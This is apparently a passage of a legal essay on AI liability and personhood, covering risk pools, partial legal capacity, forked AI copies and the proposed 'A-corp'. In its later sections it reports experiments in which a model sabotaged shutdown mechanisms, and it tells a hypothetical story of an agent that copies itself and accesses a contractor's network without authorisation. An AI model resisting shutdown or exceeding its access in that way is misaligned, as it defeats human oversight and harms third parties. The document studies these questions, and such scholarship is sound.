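This revision makes the AI a "network node" instead of a member of a new legal person. Beckers and Teubner's 2024 edition proposes network liability under existing law, but still proposes full legal subjectivity for associations as a future reform.

### When nobody can single out an actor

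In the "flash crash" of 2010, US financial markets collapsed suddenly. The authorities held one trader responsible, alleging that his algorithm had placed false orders to mislead other trading programs. Beckers and Teubner accept that false orders triggered the crash, but attribute most of the damage to high-speed trading algorithms programmed so similarly that they reinforced one another's actions. The programs traded too fast for a human to intervene.

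Teubner thinks lawyers should stop looking for an actor in such cases. The law would instead draw a boundary around a "digital problem area" and treat everything inside it as a risk pool. The boundary would depend on where collective risk management is practical and would not have to follow any company or contract. Everyone whose actions or programs fell within the area would become a member of the pool and share liability, whether or not they had agreed to it.

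Beckers and Teubner later turned the pool into a fund. In financial markets, the producers and users of trading algorithms would pay a small access fee based on their market share. A regulator would run the fund and could also order firms to change their systems, for instance by slowing down automated decisions.

The fund would compensate investors only if the algorithms had broken the law, because ordinary volatility also causes losses. This condition is hard to apply because, in the network risk Beckers and Teubner describe, each algorithm acts correctly by itself. The regulator would therefore need rules that a group of programs can break even though no single program does. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the breach to the pool. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), a largely favourable response to Teubner, the sociologist Bora doubts that "action" is the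 right word when there is no actor to attribute it to.

The revised scheme also grants personhood to fewer entities. In his English summary, Teubner wrote that all three solutions confer limited legal personhood, even on risk pools. Beckers and Teubner now reserve limited personhood for the representative. They describe a program in a risk pool as only a part of the pool, neither a person nor a member.

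Teubner considers the representative's status appropriate when algorithms act as "clearly defined actors", but Beckers and Teubner think they rarely do. They apply the user's liability first, enterprise liability if the conditions for the user's liability are not met, and the fund only if neither applies. Someone must identify an agent before using Teubner's test to establish whether its decisions are autonomous. When it becomes too difficult to identify an individual agent, he stops looking for one and makes a group pay.

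### Partial legal capacity

The representative's status builds on *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, a German legal concept that lets an entity hold some rights or duties and not others. The German law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer argues separately for applying it to AI. His *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a company that has not yet been registered. It can already make sales and employment contracts, because it needs them to get started, but it cannot do anything that requires registration.

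Schirmer prefers this status to full personhood because of what he calls the "humanization trap". He argues that personhood in Western legal systems is mainly a moral matter and carries a presumption that a person can have any right. If AI systems became full persons, legislators would have to justify denying them worker protection or constitutional rights. With partial capacity, whoever wants to add a right has to show that the system's function requires it.

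Schirmer says that, at present, this function is to be a "sophisticated servant". A trading algorithm trades on the account of whoever deploys it, and a driverless car drives because its passenger wants to get somewhere. He therefore proposes much the same status as that of Teubner's representative, but without relying on a theory of communication. He presents it as a temporary solution while nobody knows how AI will develop. His argument depends on AI systems having no interests that need protection from their owners, and he accepts that this could change.

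On the loosest Orthodox View, a single right or duty would make an AI a legal person, so a defender of that view might find partial capacity puzzling. In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, Mocanu (2022) argues that partial capacity is a possible solution for AI only under Kurki's Bundle Theory. She adds that if partial capacity can be applied to AI, this helps to confirm the theory. She then proposes her own variation, which she calls a gradient theory.

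Mocanu's "only if" seems too strong as a claim about legal practice, since German lawyers were using partial capacity for unregistered companies before Kurki published his theory. It is more plausible as a claim about coherence. With Kurki's incidents, we can state exactly what Teubner's agent has. It has the competence to bind someone else, and it is responsible for breaches only in the sense that another party pays for them. It has no property, standing or protection of its own. On Kurki's theory, that is probably too little to make it a legal person, although Teubner speaks of limited legal personhood.

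### Does AI personhood shield the people behind it?

Chesterman worries that making a machine liable would let its makers disclaim responsibility. The problem is most serious if the machine has no money, because the victim would then win a judgment but collect nothing. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but by 2020 it saw no need for this status. According to Mocanu, the main practical objection was that liability means little unless the liable party has assets.

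This objection is strong against electronic persons that pay for their own mistakes, but with Teubner's representative, the company still pays. Recognising K1's misconduct would make the broker liable where, according to Teubner, the broker would otherwise escape liability. Mocanu also cites an argument that AI personhood can strengthen liability, because a victim could deal with one AI instead of tracing everyone who built, sold and operated it across several countries.

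The people behind the AI still have some protection. Under Beckers and Teubner's rules for representatives, only the user is liable for the agent's wrong decisions. Beckers and Teubner reject the complaint that this is unfair to users, because the user chose to delegate the task. Manufacturers remain liable for defective products, but they say that product liability leaves considerable gaps. If the user is a company with no money and the product was not defective, the victim may still get nothing.

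### Is an unpredictable program an actor?

In autumn 2019 the German legal site Verfassungsblog published several responses to Teubner's article. One of them, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019), examines the philosophical assumptions behind his use of agency and responsibility. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), the legal scholar Marietta Auer criticises the same assumptions from within private law. She argues that unpredictability is not autonomy, since road traffic and construction also involve unpredictable risks. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own life through legal acts such as contracts, and she thinks only human beings have it.

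Auer also finds Teubner's treatment of intention circular. The rules on representatives apply to someone who makes a declaration of their own. Software could be treated similarly only if it did something comparable, which she thinks Teubner assumes instead of proving. She does not accept that a system of communication has to be a legal subject. By that reasoning, she says, ecosystems would qualify too, and she would rather give legal capacity to forests and ponds.

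Bora defends Teubner by denying that persons exist before communication. On his view, people create a person when they treat something as the source of a message. He judges software by whether it can take turns in a conversation, with "I" and "you" changing reference as the speaker changes, not by whether it has a will. This could explain how a customer comes to treat a program as an actor, but it does not establish that a court should do the same, which is the step Auer disputes.

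Her remaining objections concern liability. She points out that the law leaves many accidental losses with the people who suffer them, so an uncompensated loss is not in itself a defect that lawmakers must fix. She also sees no sense in threatening software with liability when programmers could build it not to exceed its authority. Teubner can answer that his rules put the financial pressure on the user, who can choose a better agent or delegate less.

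But Auer thinks courts can put pressure on users without giving software any legal status, by developing stricter duties of care and shifting the burden of proof. Teubner's equal-treatment argument is a good reason to compensate a customer for a machine's mistake as for an employee's, but a weaker reason to make the machine a legal subject, because a legislature could make users liable for their software's decisions as if an employee had made them.

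## Does splitting personhood into incidents avoid choosing which copy is the person?

Splitting personhood into incidents avoids the choice in some cases, mostly those about money. If an AI has forked and a supplier wants to be paid, a court can look for the account liable for the debt without deciding which copy is the original. This doesn't work for a law that protects an AI for its own sake.

### The case for splitting

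A human being holds all her incidents of legal personhood in one body. The same woman owns the house, signs the contract and goes to prison for fraud, so a court that identifies her has identified the holder of every right and duty at issue. If legal personhood is a cluster of incidents, as Kurki argues, an AI's incidents don't have to stay together. Legislators could attach property and contracts to a registered platform, duties of conduct to each agent that a firm deploys, and protection from deletion to each running instance.

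Suppose the bakery's ordering agent has forked and both copies buy flour. To get paid, the mill looks up the platform named in the contract. A regulator who catches one copy lying to suppliers orders the bakery to stop that copy. If the copies mattered for their own sake, a separate rule could protect each of them. None of this requires anyone to decide which copy is the real agent. The law already treats companies somewhat similarly, since a company can be registered in one country and resident for tax in another without a court having to decide which country is its real home.

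This argument, the replies to it and the examples below are inferences from Kurki's and Teubner's theories, not claims that either of them makes.

One objection is that each incident still needs a holder. If a duty falls on "the deployed agent", a court can't tell who owes it until it decides whether two copies count as one deployment or two. Splitting personhood therefore replaces one question with several smaller ones. This still helps if the smaller questions are easier, as they usually are for contracts.

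Incidents also depend on one another. Kurki accepts that a court can fine an AI only if the AI can own property, and Solum's trustee could buy insurance only if it could make contracts. Suppose copy A defrauds a supplier, but the money is on a platform that A shares with copy B. The supplier gets nothing unless it can collect from that money, in which case B's earnings pay for A's fraud. Legislators would need a rule for when one copy's assets can be taken to cover another's liabilities, and that rule would decide which copies the law treats as one.

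### Two copies and €100,000

The law also has to keep track of the holders as agents fork and merge. Suppose an agent's platform holds €100,000 when the agent forks. Copy A then runs up debts of €90,000 and copy B debts of €10,000, and neither has anything of value left from the spending. How much the creditors get depends on whether the fork divided the platform.

| | Assets | Debts | Creditors receive | Creditors lose | Left over |
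|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared platform | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Separate platform for A | €50,000 | €90,000 | €50,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
| Separate platform for B | €50,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 | €40,000 |

The copies do the same things in both cases. With one platform everyone gets paid, and with two, A's creditors lose €40,000 while B keeps €40,000. The court needs to know how many platforms there are, which it can look up in a register, but knowing which copy was the original would not help it.

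So far the example supports splitting, but the register records only what the law allows people to enter. If an owner may divide a platform whenever an agent forks, she can give the risky business to a copy with very little money. Legislators would have to decide when a fork may divide the assets, and whether both copies are liable for debts from before the fork.

A merge before payment raises the same issue. If the owner combines the two platforms, their combined €100,000 covers all the debts and A's creditors lose nothing. If she combines only the programs, one agent manages two platforms and A's creditors still lose €40,000. Combining the platforms can also hurt B's creditors. If A had owed €110,000, the combined debts would be €120,000, and creditors who shared the money in proportion would each get about 83 percent of what they were owed. B's creditors would get roughly €1,700 less than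 without the merge.

Teubner's representatives own nothing, so forking them cannot divide any money. If A and B represent the same company, the company is the buyer whichever copy signs. But suppose the company has set a spending limit of €95,000. Both copies have stayed within the limit if it applies to each separately, but they have exceeded it by €5,000 if they share it. B's purchase might be the one that exceeded the shared limit, even though B spent only a ninth as much as A. B's supplier might then have neither a binding contract nor compensation, unless the company had led the supplier to believe that B had the authority. The company could prevent this by stating whether the limit covers all copies together.

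### Deleting one of two copies

Suppose an AI matters for its own sake and the law bans deleting it. Its operator makes an exact copy, runs both for a month, and then deletes one. If what matters is the character and memories the copies share, the operator has destroyed only a month's experience. If each running copy is a subject with its own life, the operator has killed someone.

A register could list one AI or two, but the entry would not show which description is right. Debts exist only through law, so a platform owes €90,000 if it is legally liable for that sum. But whether a deletion destroys someone does not depend on what an official has recorded.

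If legislators protected every instance as a precaution, an operator whose agent started a hundred copies for a minute's work could never delete any of them. Protecting only the last remaining copy would let the operator delete the other ninety-nine, but each deletion might be a killing.

The behaviour of AI systems is limited evidence of whether a model and its copy are one being. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models have self-interested concern for their copies. Even if they do, that would not show that a model and its copy are one being, since a parent may care more about a child's survival than her own.

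The AI company Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models sometimes try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this would reassure an AI only if what Anthropic preserves shares that AI's goals. An instance that wanted to finish its own project might gain nothing from having its weights preserved.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib address copying directly, but they ask who should be liable and set aside whether AIs matter morally. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of cheap open-source models that probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without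 authorisation. The open-source models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

The law needs two kinds of identification. Thin identity ties each AI action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can deter the AIs themselves.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough because people delegate work to AI agents so that they don't have to watch every decision. If a shop employee committed murder and the law could punish only the shop, it could not deter the person best placed to prevent the killing.

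To deter, punishment also has to fall on the right agent. In another of their examples, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes or give her own assets to Betty so that nobody can seize them. The law should then treat the twins as one agent and punish both. On this view, the right way to count agents depends on their goals.

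None of the obvious units of personhood reliably matches a single set of goals. Counting by weights would treat a copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and a copy told to book one to Copenhagen as one person, even though they may compete for the same budget. Counting by instance would separate seventeen copies that pursue one goal together. An agent may get new weights, instructions and memories until it is unclear whether the old agent still exists. Hardware is no better, because a single conversation can run on chips in several data centres. Groups that work together may disband within minutes.

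### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to leave the counting to a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. An A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry records its owners and the public keys that let others check its digital signatures.

An AI that holds the matching private key can do anything the A-corp may lawfully do. It can also issue tokens with narrower powers, so that one copy may only read network settings and another may spend up to $100. A bank checks that the token is valid and covers the payment, and does not need to know whether today's copy is the same agent as yesterday's.

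Anything an AI did with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not defend itself by arguing that a rogue copy went beyond its job. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could reach their other assets if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little money for its business. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs to use A-corps for actions that affect the public, because voluntary use would not be enough to protect people who never chose to deal with an AI, such as someone hit by an AI-driven car.

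If both copies in the €100,000 example worked for one A-corp, all the creditors would get paid. If the bank kept a running total for each token, copies using the same token would share its spending limit, and copies with a token each would have separate limits.

The A-corp gives these clear answers because it puts property, contracts and liability back together in one holder. It therefore supports only part of the case for splitting. The court doesn't have to choose between the copies, but the incidents that depend on one another stay together. The A-corp does not help with the deletion case. Arbel and colleagues suggest treating an AI's survival as the survival of its A-corp, but admit this is incomplete because an instance may also care about its own existence.

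### Would an A-corp behave like one agent?

Thin identity follows from the registry, which names the human owners. Thick identity is a prediction about how AIs will behave. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and they would hold both through A-corps. An AI with the private key therefore has a reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. The Istanbul copy might first let the Copenhagen copy research taxi prices, then trust it with more tasks later.

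Arbel and colleagues expect some keyholders to choose badly. Their rivals inside the A-corp would then spend its money on other goals until it could no longer pay for computing power. Over time, most of the remaining A-corps would have AIs that worked towards compatible goals.

This is plausible for a long-running business, where a bad decision today leaves the AI worse off tomorrow. An instance that exists for ten minutes to complete one task may not care what happens to the A-corp afterwards. The keyholder can limit that instance's powers, but an instance with narrow powers can still do harm, as the internet story shows.

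A copied key causes more trouble, because an operator could copy the keyholding AI together with its private key, and both copies could then sign for the A-corp. If each copy wanted to be the one to achieve the goal, each would have a reason to get to the bank account first. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI with such goals to avoid sharing top-level powers with its copies, but here the operator made the copy. The owner could cancel the key and issue a new one, but she would again have to choose which copy got it. She could choose for any reason she liked, and her choice would not affect the A-corp's creditors.

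If badly run A-corps are left to fail, they may run out of money before they pay their victims. And the A-corps that survive won't necessarily obey the law. An A-corp whose AIs all worked towards the same fraud would be a coherent agent, and it could do well if the authorities rarely caught it.

Owners might also set up a separate A-corp for each risky copy, which would recreate the two-platform problem. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and funding cost money, and that the telephone company AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But one underfunded A-corp is enough to keep A's creditors from reaching B's money, unless courts are willing to let them reach the owner's other assets.

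Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation of how language models respond to changing legal incentives. It is relevant to whether liability can influence an AI's decisions, but not to whether groups of AIs would sort themselves into stable companies.

In 2018 the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki criticized the broader idea of giving AIs a company to run. He argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he thought such businesses would be useful mostly for crime and might move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could require registration for access to American markets and computing power. This would work against an A-corp that needed those markets, but less well against one that could buy computing power elsewhere.

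Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy AI, because existing technical and commercial systems restrain much bad behaviour by agents. Maarten Herbosch thinks agents must consult humans too often for electronic personhood to be attractive. Arbel and colleagues call this dated, since agents now complete long tasks alone. Desai and Riedl's objection is harder to dismiss, because a registry could tie AI actions to humans without making the AI's company liable.

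Under Teubner's risk pool, a court also doesn't have to find the copy that caused the harm. But the pool deters no particular actor, whereas Arbel and colleagues try to create actors that the law can deter. If one A-corp's agents break into a network, a pool would make careful firms pay for someone else's wrong. In a flash crash, a regulator might use the registry to identify every A-corp that traded and still not find that any of them did wrong. A pool would suit that case better, and the registry would help the regulator work out who should pay into it.

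### Argentina's bill on companies run by AI

Argentina's President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May 2026 to create a new category for companies run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

Accounts of the original text conflict. Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the text required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) describes a bill that let companies leave administrative decisions to AI without specifying that anyone had to answer for them.

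La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reported that Senator Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, objected that nobody would answer for the harm such companies caused. On 19 August the leader of the government's senators, Patricia Bullrich, announced a change. Every automated company would need a responsible person, either a human or another company, and its board would include at least one company competent to control automated systems. The wording was not yet final. If another company can be the responsible person, legislators need to ensure that a human is responsible for that company.

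The bill does not seem to have reached a Senate vote by early December. Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) names four of the bills on the agenda for that month's extraordinary sessions, and the companies bill is not among them.

iProfesional describes a dispute over who answers for an automated company, and mentions no rule for identifying the AI in charge. Bullrich's change would provide something like thin identity. If copies of the company's AI signed conflicting contracts, a supplier would know whom to sue, but the company would still need its own rules about which copy could sign.
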